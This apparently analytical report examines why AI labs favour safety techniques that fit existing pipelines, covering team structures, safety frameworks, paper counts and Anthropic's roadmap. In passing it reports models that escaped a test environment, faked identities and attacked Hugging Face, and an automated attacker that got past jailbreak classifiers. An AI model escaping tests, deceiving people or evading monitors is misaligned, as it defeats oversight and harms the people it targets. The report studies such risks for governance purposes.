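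Labs can meet that demand with monitors and classifiers, but they could hardly meet it with anything disruptive, because the schedule ends less than two months after the December meeting. Pretraining alone took the small Olmo 3 team about a month and a half. A short deadline favors techniques that fit the existing pipeline, regardless of the intent behind it. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

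Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI relies heavily on documents. Labs that sign it write a safety framework and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards. A lab can fill much of the report with test results and filter statistics it already has. The lab could also describe an interpretability gate, but it doesn't need one to comply.

Insurers have a more direct interest in preventing losses. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that competition already rewards labs for fixing frequent failures such as made-up answers, because customers notice them, but gives labs much less reason to prevent rare disasters. Existing AI insurance has the same bias, since it covers small and medium-sized product accidents.

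Liability also gives labs only a weak incentive to prevent the largest harms. Suppose a disaster would cost $500 billion, but the lab that caused it could pay only $20 billion. A technique that lowers the chance of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points is worth $500 million to society but only $20 million to the lab. If the technique costs $100 million, the lab won't adopt it. Trout thinks the race for market share distorts labs' decisions more than this limit on what they can pay, partly because companies such as Google could afford a $20 billion bill.

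Trout proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophes, ideally through one specialised insurer that the labs own together. The insurer would share the cost of safety research and spread the results, which would help with the problem of copying. It would probably pay for tests of dangerous capabilities, ways to control untrustworthy AI agents, and possibly interpretability. But Trout does not expect insurers to pay for entirely new ways of building AI that have no bearing on the products they insure, so even this scheme would leave out something like C.

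Anthropic's biological and chemical classifiers are an exception to the claim that labs neglect rare disasters. But the company could add them at the end of the pipeline, which suggests that what labs neglect depends on the kind of technique as well as the kind of risk.

### When a demand is easy to check

Techniques that are easy to audit don't always fit a lab's existing pipeline. A formal proof is about the easiest safeguard to check, but regulators can't demand one about a model until there is a specification to prove it against. An auditor could also easily check whether a lab had set a release threshold in advance and kept to it, even if the science behind the threshold was poor.

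Demands that are easy to check can be good for safety. Redwood Research favours AI control, which aims to stop a model from doing serious harm even if the model is trying to. One reason is that outsiders can evaluate control more reliably than they can evaluate a model's goals. A technique that still works when a company adopts it reluctantly has an advantage over one that needs sincere effort.

Outside pressure may also be the most likely way to change who can stop a release, since executives have little reason to give up that power. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes several levels of assurance, with more effort where people need more confidence. An audit at a demanding level could become a condition for release. The Accord's board committees could take on a similar role, but for now their stated job is to review whether the company has complied.

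After US export controls took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, Anthropic brought them back with a new classifier. Even an outsider who can stop a release may accept a sustaining fix, especially when the complaint is about one jailbreak and the company can show that it no longer works.

### Automated research and the advantage of a clear score

AI systems now do some safety research, and they are best at problems where results can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work on ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

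Models are much worse at deciding what is worth trying. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time, so the evidence that the model had any judgment is weak. In a rerun in November, two newer models scored near chance and another scored below it.

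This combination probably strengthens labs' existing preference for techniques that fit their pipelines. An agent can try a hundred variations of a filter or a fine-tuning recipe in the time it takes to train one model with a new architecture, and can quickly see which scored best. A research programme that needs years of work before anyone can measure its success depends much more on the kind of judgment that *TASTE* tested.

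Automation could also free up money for expensive techniques. Suppose it cuts the cost of A and B by 80% but the cost of C by only 20%. A and B now cost 0.5 together, and C costs 9.6. Before automation, a lab with an annual budget of 3 had 0.5 left after paying for A and B, and would have needed 24 years to save for C. Now it has 2.5 left and needs four years. But the lab may not save the money, because the same agents will keep offering it new techniques that cost almost nothing and improve a score within a week.

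## How does team structure affect what gets adopted?

A lab could have enough money for a disruptive technique and still not adopt it because of how it divides its staff into teams. Henderson and Clark found this pattern among makers of photolithographic aligners, the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon. Nearly every leading company invested heavily in the next kind of machine but still lost its lead. They argue that a company's organisation comes to mirror the product it already makes. Its engineers then overlook changes in how the parts work together, or find that nobody is responsible for handling them.

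### How a company comes to mirror its product

Once an industry has a dominant design, companies tend to organise their engineers around the parts of that design. A ceiling fan maker might set up a blade group and a motor group that report to the same supervisor and meet every week, because the company has learned that blades and motors affect each other.

Engineers also learn what to ignore. The people who design the fan's controller need to know the motor's torque but almost nothing about its materials, so they stop paying attention to materials. When a fan is too noisy, they know from experience to check first how the motor and its housing interact. Henderson and Clark call such habits communication channels, information filters and problem-solving strategies. These habits save a lot of time, and people soon follow them without thinking.

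The habits cause trouble when the parts stay much the same but the links between them change. If the company starts making portable fans, the blade and motor groups will go on meeting, but they may discuss the wrong things until the product fails. Even a company that recognises the change has to learn how the new arrangement works. In the 1970s, one carmaker designed a bonnet in a new, thinner steel using its traditional methods. These had worked with ordinary steel, though nobody quite knew why, but the new bonnet shook with the engine's vibrations.

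### How aligner makers lost their lead

Henderson and Clark collected the costs and sales of every aligner development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. The basic technology hardly changed over those years, but the way the parts worked together changed four times. The table gives each company's share of all sales of that type of machine up to 1986.

| Type of aligner | Leading company | Share of the previous type's leader |
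|---|---:|---:|
| Contact | Cobilt, 44% | – |
| Proximity | Canon, 67% | Cobilt, none listed |
| Scanner | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First-generation stepper | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second-generation stepper | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

Kasper Instruments, which had about half the market for contact aligners in 1973, is their most detailed case. A contact aligner presses a patterned mask against the silicon wafer, which can damage the mask, while a proximity aligner leaves a small gap between them. Kasper was the first to offer a contact aligner that could also leave a gap during exposure, but customers rarely used the feature. The mechanism that sets the gap matters in a contact aligner only while the operator lines up the mask, but in a proximity aligner it has to hold the mask at exactly the right distance during the exposure. How well it does so depends on the rest of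 the machine, and Kasper had only slightly modified its old mechanism.

When customers complained of inaccuracy, Kasper blamed errors in wafer processing because it believed they had caused most such problems with its contact aligners. Its engineers then judged Canon's rival machine by the standards they used for their own, so they gave no weight to Canon's redesigned gap mechanism. They called the machine "merely a copy", and Kasper left the industry in 1981.

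GCA made a similar mistake about Nikon's stepper. Even after it recognised the threat, it struggled to respond, because it had organised its engineers by component. Nikon had improved how the optics worked with the rest of the machine, and few people at GCA were responsible for that.

The study explains how such failures happen better than it establishes how common they are. Clark had already developed the idea in other industries, and he and his coauthor chose aligners partly because the industry offered several examples. They also acknowledge other causes, such as Kasper's manufacturing problems and repeated changes of top managers.

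### Which teams work on which stage

The labs describe their safety teams only in outline. The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) reports that Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, listed the company's groups in court testimony. Anthropic mentions its groups in its roadmap and system cards, and Google DeepMind mentions its interpretability team in its papers. The last column of the table below is inferred from what each group does.

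| Lab | Group | Work | Main pipeline stage (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety systems | Guardrails and evaluations | Evaluation, filtering in use |
| OpenAI | Preparedness | Tests for severe risks | Evaluation |
| OpenAI | Alignment | Training models to follow human values | Post-training |
| OpenAI | Model policy | Writing down how models should behave | Post-training |
| OpenAI | Investigations | Investigating misuse | Monitoring in use |
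| Anthropic | Safeguards | Preventing dangerous use | Filtering and monitoring in use |
| Anthropic | Alignment | Checking that models don't cause harm themselves | Post-training, evaluation |
| Anthropic | Interpretability | Examining model internals | Evaluation |
| Anthropic | Security | Protecting models from theft and tampering | All stages |
| Google DeepMind | Interpretability | Studying internals, including with probes | Research, monitoring in use |

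None of these groups seems to work mainly on pretraining, though security works on protecting it. Labs do some safety work at that stage, such as OpenAI's filtering of the data for gpt-oss, but a researcher with an idea for a safer architecture has no obvious team to take it to. One with an idea for a better classifier could go to safety systems at OpenAI or safeguards at Anthropic.

The power to stop a release is easier to trace. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group drawn from several teams recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and the board's safety committee oversees their decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), which is critical of the company, says the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a release. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) says a Responsible Scaling Officer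 at the company can let staff use a new model before the alignment audit is finished, and usually will.

Who decides how to pretrain a model is less clear. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered the public criticism of GPT-6 Astra's design, so he probably has a lot of influence. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, but by then researchers have already chosen the architecture.

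### Signs of the same habits in labs

Some decisions at the labs seem to reflect the habits Henderson and Clark describe. OpenAI's user trials acted as an information filter when the company released the flattering update to GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts. The trials had presumably worked well for earlier updates, but they gave little weight to a fault that users enjoyed at first. Problem-solving habits may also explain why Anthropic answered the jailbreak of Fable 5 with another classifier, although a classifier was the quickest fix available.

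Anthropic's accidental training on the chain of thought looks more like a failure to check how two systems were connected. Its training environments and its reward system could each work correctly while a fault in the connection between them exposed the model's reasoning to the reward. It's plausible that nobody checked the connection because no team was responsible for it, but Anthropic's statement about the fault doesn't confirm or rule this out.

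GPT-6 Astra fits the theory less well. Kasper's engineers could not see what was new about Canon's machine, but Pachocki had co-written a paper on how design choices could make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI also had staff working on the problem, including Tomek Korbak, another co-author, who helped look for the cause of the drop in monitorability in Astra-class models. If OpenAI changed the architecture as reported, it did so while employing people who understood the link to safety. Better communication would not have been enough, because someone also had to decide that readable reasoning mattered more than the performance gain.

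Labs are also young companies that reorganise often. Henderson and Clark's mechanism depends on habits that take time to form, and OpenAI's safety teams have rarely kept the same structure long enough to form them.

### Superalignment and the teams that followed

In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to Superalignment, a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups (Fortune, 2024). Leike wrote that safety had come second to "shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

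Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that April, later told Fortune (2024) that about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of human-level AI remained. He said the others had been "individually giving up" rather than leaving together. This is one former employee's count, but it suggests moving people to other teams did not preserve all of the work.

Christensen would probably blame competition for resources, and Leike's complaints support that explanation. Henderson and Clark's theory explains less, because OpenAI's leaders had publicly recognised the problem and assigned a team to it. Personal conflict is another possible cause. Sutskever had voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive six months before leaving, and a team can easily break up when it loses both its leaders at once.

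OpenAI has since closed or reorganised several other groups. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* lists the AGI Readiness team, which ended in October 2024, and Mission Alignment, which ended in February 2026. Mission Alignment had seven employees and existed to promote the company's mission, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The Next Web therefore overstates the resemblance when it calls the team Superalignment's successor, and the team's closure is weak evidence about technical safety research.

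The changes in the summer of 2026 affected far more of the pipeline. In July, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product.

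Both sides could be right, because disruptive techniques differ in what they require of an organisation. Adopting a safer architecture requires safety researchers to work closely with the people planning the next pretraining run, while enforcing an interpretability gate requires examiners who can say no to those people. Chen's arrangement should make it easier to try a new architecture and harder to enforce a gate, although there is no public evidence yet that it has done either.

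In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. In both accounts, as given in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), separate senior staff now handle risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI added that these staff all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

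Putting risk analysis next to the engineers who build the safeguards has clear advantages, since a central team can write warnings that nobody acts on. But GCA also organised its specialists by component, and risks can cross the boundaries between subjects. That summer, OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had escaped a test environment, faked identities and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Understanding such an incident takes knowledge of hacking, deception and how the tests work. Jain's position makes her responsible for the whole, but she needs the time and authority to act on it. In August, OpenAI slowed its next model after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached a critical threshold, so the company could still hold back after the reorganisation.

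### Anthropic's moonshot projects

Anthropic has tried to coordinate its teams by publishing deadlines. Anthropic (2026) says in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that many of its goals need people in different departments to work together "across reporting lines". It hopes that making these goals public will act as a "forcing function", as it believes its safety framework did when the company was preparing its ASL-3 protections.

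Anthropic's goals in February 2026 included starting one to three "moonshot" security projects, meant to protect the company from the best-resourced attackers in the world. By early April, it had chosen two. One would test working on isolated networks at a small scale, with limited remote connections and strict physical security. An inventory of the necessary components, with estimates of cost and time, was due on May 15. The other was a prototype, due on September 30, of "provable inference", a way to prove that an output came from a particular set of model weights. If an attacker secretly altered a model, the check should reveal it.

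On May 5, Anthropic moved the deadline for the isolated-network inventory to September 30 as well. It wanted to use the staff and resources for "Leveling up across the board", a goal made up of many ordinary security improvements. It expected these improvements to bring larger safety benefits, and it had come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, when powerful AI might arrive. The date for provable inference didn't change.

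Anthropic's reasoning makes sense for security, where an attacker needs only one way in. Suppose there are ten independent routes, each with a 5% chance of working in a given year. The chance that at least one works is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{10} \approx 40\%$$

Closing one route completely lowers this to 37%, while halving the chance of success on each of the ten lowers it to 22%. An isolated network that closed eight routes would lower it to about 10%, but only after the lab had finished building the network. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a company that expects danger soon might prefer many small repairs.

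The delay still fits the pattern of the safety techniques, because when resources were short, Anthropic delayed the more disruptive project. Isolated networks resemble a disruptive technique because they would change how people work at nearly every stage of the pipeline, although they protect the model without changing its behaviour. Provable inference is more like a sustaining technique because it adds a check where the model runs. Two projects are too few to establish a tendency, and Anthropic may have been right about which work was more urgent.

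Both projects had produced something by the autumn. On October 19, Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved the substance of the isolated-network goal. It had built prototype environments to measure lost productivity, listed the controls it would need and begun using some of them regularly. It had prioritised other work over physical security. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, a better outcome than its doubts in May suggested.

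The provable-inference prototype now runs on Anthropic's production systems. The company renamed the technique "inference verification" because it found that other methods could also provide the assurance it wanted. While building the prototype, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic, which has already exposed one harmless fault.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi objects that Anthropic can change its plans at any time, so outsiders have to trust it. The May delay supports this objection. But Anthropic announced the delay before the deadline, gave reasons and met the new date. Outsiders couldn't have checked any of this if the plan had been private.

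### A separate unit and the handover problem

Christensen advises established companies to set up a separate unit that can develop its own processes and pursue a disruptive innovation without the main business's permission. Christensen and colleagues cite Clark Gilbert's 2005 study of how newspapers responded to digital media. Managers who saw the internet as a threat invested more in it than those who saw it as an opportunity, but money alone did not overcome their other habits. One newspaper kept its lead in the move from print to digital, and unlike its competitors, it had made its digital venture separate from the start. Studies of computers, semiconductors and disk drives reached a similar conclusion.

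Superalignment resembles the first half of Gilbert's story, since OpenAI described a threat and promised resources to meet it. But the team was never as independent as the newspaper's digital venture, because it depended on the rest of the company for compute.

Full independence would also be a problem for a safety unit inside a lab, because the unit usually has no product. A digital newspaper can publish its own stories and sell its own advertising, but a safety unit must eventually hand its work to the teams that train and run the main models, and those teams have their own deadlines and habits. The handover is easiest when the unit has made something small that fits an existing stage of the pipeline. OpenAI's alignment team could hand over preference fine-tuning because the company could apply it to a finished GPT-3. Google's probe research informed the monitors in Gemini for much the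 same reason.

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers have had no such handover. The researchers could train small models without disturbing anyone, but releasing one would require the people in charge of pretraining, chips and customer service systems to change their work. A separate unit protects an idea like this early on, but it can also let the rest of the lab ignore it, since nobody outside the unit has to learn about it.

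Anthropic's interpretability work shows that lack of time can be as much of an obstacle to adoption as habit. The company has included this work in recent system cards, but it warned in its former goals that applying the methods to a new frontier model might take longer than the time available before release. Even an interpretability team that shares the alignment team's goals and works closely with it can finish examining a model after the release. Anthropic could address this by starting the examination earlier in training or by delaying the release until it is finished.

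### Organisations outside the labs

An outside organisation has even more freedom. LawZero, the non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop his Scientist AI, has no existing product or pipeline to protect, but no major lab is publicly known to have used its work in a released model. Guide Labs didn't need another lab to adopt its work because it trained and released its own interpretable model, though that model is much smaller than those the leading labs sell.

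Labs have taken up outsiders' work more readily when it fits something they already do. For example, the start-up Theorem worked with Anthropic to verify software libraries, which required no change to Claude's design.

Outside evaluators could also help by examining connections that no internal team is responsible for. Anthropic has agreed to embed independent evaluators with deeper access to its models and internal information than outsiders usually get. These evaluators could ask how a training environment feeds into the reward, or whether a change to the architecture will break a monitor. But they need staff who will talk to them to be useful.

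Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026, write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company used to encourage staff to draw on independent safety organisations, and that their former colleagues are now afraid to do so. They and OpenAI disagree about the circumstances of the firings, and they are hardly neutral witnesses, but they had used these channels themselves. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside evaluator METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

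## What do labs' papers and safety frameworks show?

A lab's research papers show what its scientists work on. Its safety framework sets out which risks it tests for and what it will do about them, so it shows what the lab's executives are prepared to promise. Labs have published many papers on interpretability, but it has only a vague role in Anthropic's safety framework, the oldest such framework.

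### Eighty papers from three labs

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They wanted to help governments and philanthropists avoid paying for research that labs would do anyway. They searched the companies' websites and looked on a preprint server for papers with safety-related words in the title and a first author at one of the labs. They found 80 papers and put each in the category that fitted it best.

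| Category | Aim | Papers | Forecast of labs' interest |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Human feedback | Training on people's judgments, even of answers that are hard to judge | 31 (39%) | Stays high |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translating a model's internals into concepts people understand | 19 (24%) | Stays high |
| Robustness | Acceptable behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 (13%) | Stays high |
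| Safety evaluations | Testing for dangerous abilities | 9 (11%) | Stays high |
| Power-seeking | Measuring and reducing attempts to gain power | 3 (4%) | Some growth |
| Honest AI | Getting models to report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 (4%) | Some growth |
| Safety by design | Alternatives to deep learning that might be safer from the start | 2 (3%) | Little growth |
| Unlearning | Removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 (3%) | Some growth |
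| Model organisms | Building models with a known fault in order to study it | 1 (1%) | Little growth |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks from AI systems interacting with each other | 0 | Little growth |
| Control | Preventing harm from a model that may be trying to cause it | 0 | Some growth |

The safety by design category only partly matches disruptive techniques, so its low figure is imperfect evidence that labs neglect them. The category covers ideas such as AI systems with formal safety proofs and software copies of human brains. One of its two papers is about how to define an agent and doesn't propose a new model design. A change that makes an ordinary network easier to understand, such as Anthropic's softmax linear units, would probably count as interpretability instead.

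### Reputation, regulation and usefulness

Labs don't publish everything, so Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company gains from each kind of safety research. They considered three incentives: a better reputation with customers and potential employees, easier compliance with regulation, and more useful models. They left out lab leaders' values, because they couldn't tell how those values affect the choice of research and thought profit might matter more as the stakes grew.

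Human feedback does well on all three. It makes chatbots less likely to offend users or produce illegal content, and much more helpful. Even within this area, Delaney and colleagues expected labs to prefer methods that were ready to use. They contrast reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with debate, in which two AI models argue and a person judges, because debate might need years of research before it became useful.

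The business case for interpretability is weaker. Few customers notice it. It might help a lab comply with rules that require explanations of AI decisions, but a lab might also worry that progress in interpretability would bring such rules sooner. Understanding models better could lead to better products, though it is unclear which ones. The clearest benefit is in hiring, because good interpretability research impresses technical people.

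Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks this kind of reputation has a strong effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an obvious stake in this story, but it plausibly explains how a technique could spread without bringing in revenue. This would work best for practices that job candidates can see from outside, which favours published research over internal procedures.

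Labs have little incentive to pursue safety by design. The research is too speculative to attract much public attention, regulators can't sensibly require a breakthrough, and the results seem unlikely to improve products as long as the usual methods keep working. Delaney and colleagues add that labs would find it hard to leave deep learning without a well-researched alternative.

The three incentives together predict much the same pattern as the distinction between sustaining and disruptive techniques, even though none of them is about the pipeline. Techniques that fit a lab's pipeline also tend to pay off sooner. The 80 papers therefore can't show whether labs avoid disruptive research because it would disrupt them or because they expect too little benefit from it.

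### The papers the search missed

Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, estimated that the study had missed about half of his company's output on mechanistic interpretability. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the study, he listed three missing papers, two more that would fit a broader definition, and two blog posts that he considered as good as the short Anthropic updates in the sample.

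Delaney replied that most of the missing papers had none of the search terms in their titles and no link on the company's website. He said adding them by hand would have been unfair to the other companies, whose missing papers nobody had listed. He had counted Anthropic's updates because Anthropic called them papers on its website.

Including all seven of Conmy's additions would bring interpretability to 26 of 87 papers, or 30%, still behind human feedback at 36%. Delaney and colleagues suggested that interpretability might rank so high because of Anthropic's history and values, since Anthropic had written 12 of the interpretability papers. (They give the total there as 17, but their table has 19.) With the additions, Anthropic's share would fall from 63% of 19 papers to 46% of 26, so interpretability looks less like one company's speciality than the original count suggested.

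Stein-Perlman makes the more basic criticism that counting papers is crude because it ignores their quality. A paper that introduces RLHF for language models counts the same as one that reports a small improvement to it.

### How the forecast turned out

The forecast about safety by design has held up well. OpenAI has since built weight-sparse transformers, but these are small research models that still use deep learning. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists work on the formal verification of software and on provable inference. Both use methods that fit Delaney and colleagues' idea of safety by design, but they protect the systems around a model and don't change the model's own design.

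The forecast was less accurate for model organisms. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to be reluctant to publicise misaligned models they had built themselves, since these could alarm the public, encourage regulation and create legal liability. They thought Anthropic might continue the work anyway, and it has. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had used model organisms to test its arguments that its models are safe, though less extensively than it had planned. Its August risk report also cites experience with deliberately bad training processes as a reason to think severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. The work is no longer confined to one lab, since OpenAI has studied models that became broadly misaligned after narrow training.

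Fit with the pipeline explains this mistake better than the three incentives do. To use model organisms, a team trains a faulty copy of a model and checks whether its auditors find the fault. This doesn't change how the lab builds or releases anything, so in this report's terms model organisms are a sustaining technique at the evaluation stage. Delaney and colleagues grouped them with safety by design because both promised little commercial benefit, but model organisms were far easier to adopt.

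The sample had no papers on control. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post asked why control was not on the list of neglected subjects, since the study had found hardly any commercial reason to pursue it. Delaney and colleagues had predicted that labs would take it up if outsiders showed it was promising. That prediction now looks right, because Anthropic's current policy mentions limiting what its own models can do inside the company, reviewing the code they write and monitoring their behaviour, all of which are forms of control.

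Labs have also done more on honest AI, the category that includes monitoring a model's chain of thought. Delaney and colleagues favoured making a finished model unlearn dangerous knowledge. They expected that leaving this knowledge out of the training data would work less well and might damage the model's general abilities, but Anthropic's later experiment with filtered data gave more encouraging results.

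The forecast for multi-agent safety is hard to judge because the starting figure of zero was too low. The search missed Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between AI agents that Google DeepMind had already published.

### A much larger count

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted 1,178 safety and reliability papers. That is nearly 15 times Delaney and colleagues' total, mostly because the two groups counted different things.

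| | Delaney and colleagues | Strauss and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2022 to July 2024 | January 2020 to March 2025 |
| Institutions | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | The same three, Meta, Microsoft and six US universities |
| Safety papers | 80 | 1,178, of which 383 are from companies |
| Subject | Technical research on developing safe models | Also policy research and research on models in use |
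| Papers with authors from several institutions | Usually go to the first author's | Divided in proportion to the authors |
| Classification | People, with a language model as a check | Mainly a language model |

Under the proportional method, a paper with two authors from OpenAI and two from elsewhere counts as half a paper for OpenAI. Strauss and colleagues took most of their data from a public database that contained no Anthropic papers, so they added Anthropic papers from the company's website and from Delaney and colleagues' list. Any agreement between the two studies about Anthropic therefore partly reflects shared data.

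Researchers found that companies' safety research concentrates on aligning and testing models, mostly before release, while universities publish far more on bias. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers covered any of a set of risks from products in use, such as medical errors, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% of the universities' papers. The researchers identified those papers by keyword search, so they will have missed some.

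Strauss and colleagues also measured influence by counting citations, but one paper can change those totals a lot. They mention in a footnote that the InstructGPT paper, which has about 13,000 citations, seems to be missing. Adding it would raise OpenAI's total for all generative AI research, about 17,700, by nearly three-quarters.

Delaney and colleagues fear that labs will neglect long-term research into safer kinds of AI, while Strauss and colleagues think that labs pay too much attention to speculative future dangers and too little to the harm their products do now. Both could be right, since labs publish most about post-training and evaluation and much less about what comes before and after. Strauss and colleagues blame this imbalance on commercial incentives and a philosophy that treats the model as the source of danger. A simpler reason may be that most of the labs' safety researchers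 work on post-training and evaluation.

### Why papers don't measure adoption

Papers are a poor guide to which safety techniques labs use. Judging by papers alone, interpretability would be the most important technique after human feedback. Anthropic uses it as evidence in its system cards, but no lab is publicly known to have made it a condition of releasing a model.

Classifiers, by contrast, check the traffic of some of the most widely used AI products, yet Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their database. Their data ended in March 2025, before Anthropic and Google published their work on activation probes, so the count would be higher today. Still, four papers was very few for a technique that companies were already using.

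Secrecy may partly explain this, because it affects some subjects more than others. Labs have more reason to withhold a paper on how a filter works, which can help people get past it, than one on how a network represents the idea of a city. Delaney and colleagues make this point about robustness research, which they suspect is less neglected than their count suggests. Strauss and colleagues found signs that companies published less in 2024 than in 2023, perhaps for competitive reasons, with an especially steep drop at Google DeepMind. As labs become more secretive, a growing share of the papers they publish will be ones that reveal little.

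Publishing a paper also requires much less agreement within a lab than changing a release does. A few researchers can write about a model's internals with their managers' approval. Making a release depend on an interpretability test would require the people who run the launch to accept that a result could stop it. Paper counts therefore measure how easily researchers can work on a technique rather than how easily the company can use it.

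### Which techniques Anthropic promises to use

A safety framework should be better evidence of adoption, because it describes what the company will do with its models. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own. The table classifies the techniques in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8.

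| Technique | Wording | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Anthropic will "maintain or improve" protections that include classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers | Requirement with a minimum standard |
| Interpretability | Alignment assessments will be "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability" | Goal without a minimum standard |
| Monitoring AI development inside the company | Anthropic will keep comprehensive records and use AI to search them for problems | Goal |
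| Limiting and reviewing what models do inside the company | A convincing safety argument "will likely include" some combination of such measures | Example |
| Preference fine-tuning | Not named | – |
| Activation probes | Not named | – |
| Formal verification of a model | Not named | – |
| Safer architecture | Not named | – |

The first two rows differ greatly in how easily they can be checked. An outsider with enough access could test whether today's classifiers are as robust as those of 2025, but nobody could say exactly when an assessment starts to use interpretability "meaningfully". Anthropic's recent models already need the classifiers, while the wording on interpretability is part of the company's plans for AI that can automate the work of its own researchers. Anthropic thinks such AI could arrive as soon as early 2027.

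A company may use a technique that its policy doesn't mention. Anthropic uses preference fine-tuning on every model, but its policy omits it, presumably because a company doesn't need a policy to make it do what its product depends on. Probes are also missing, but they are only one way to build a classifier. The absence of formal verification and safer architectures is stronger evidence of neglect, since they are also missing from the policy's column of ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Most of those recommendations, though, are that a developer should make a strong argument that its models are safe, and they leave the choice of techniques open.

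Anthropic planned the classifiers in some detail before it needed them. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) described four future layers of protection against misuse: controls on who gets access, classifiers that act while the model is answering, slower classifiers that look for threats afterwards, and a procedure for responding quickly to new jailbreaks. All four belong to the last stage of the pipeline. The company activated protections of this kind in 2025.

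### Two goals with different endings

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap had one goal for testing classifiers and another that included interpretability. The testing goal was to be as good at finding jailbreaks by January 2027 as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty combined. Anthropic met this goal in October 2026. It tested three generations of its biological weapons classifiers by having an automated attacker try to get past each one with eight forbidden questions. The attacker beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

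This is impressive, but it is also a reason to worry about the classifiers, since other people may build similar attackers. A bounty in which human experts find little is weaker evidence of safety if a machine can find more in a weekend.

The second goal covered systematic assessments of whether Claude behaves as its constitution describes. Anthropic wanted interpretability to add information that behavioural tests alone would miss. It had only moderate confidence that it would meet this part of the goal, but high confidence that it would meet the others. In October 2026 it retired the whole goal in its current form while it considers which goals work best for alignment. Anthropic wrote in its update that interpretability has become an important part of the assessments, but did not say whether it has added anything the behavioural tests would have missed.

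Anthropic's roadmap no longer has a dated goal for interpretability, although the wording in the main policy remains, and retiring the goal doesn't mean that the company has stopped the work. The classifier goal had a clear endpoint because the company could compare two sets of jailbreaks. Nobody has an equally good way to measure what examining a model's internals adds, so a company that manages its safety work through public deadlines will find it easier to set them for classifiers.

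### What changed in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced that commitment.

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do on its own from what it thinks every developer should do, and promises only the first. It publishes a roadmap of goals that it calls public but not binding. Every three to six months, it also publishes a risk report on how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risk.

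The new policy also has no fixed lists of safeguards for future models. Earlier versions defined AI Safety Levels, each with its own required controls. Anthropic found such lists too rigid and now prefers to describe the kind of argument a developer should be able to make. In 2024, the company had already replaced tests chosen in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold, because its best tests changed too often.

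Anthropic has now moved away from nearly all standards set in advance, so interpretability is not unusual in lacking one. The exception is the classifiers, whose minimum standard the company kept in the new policy.

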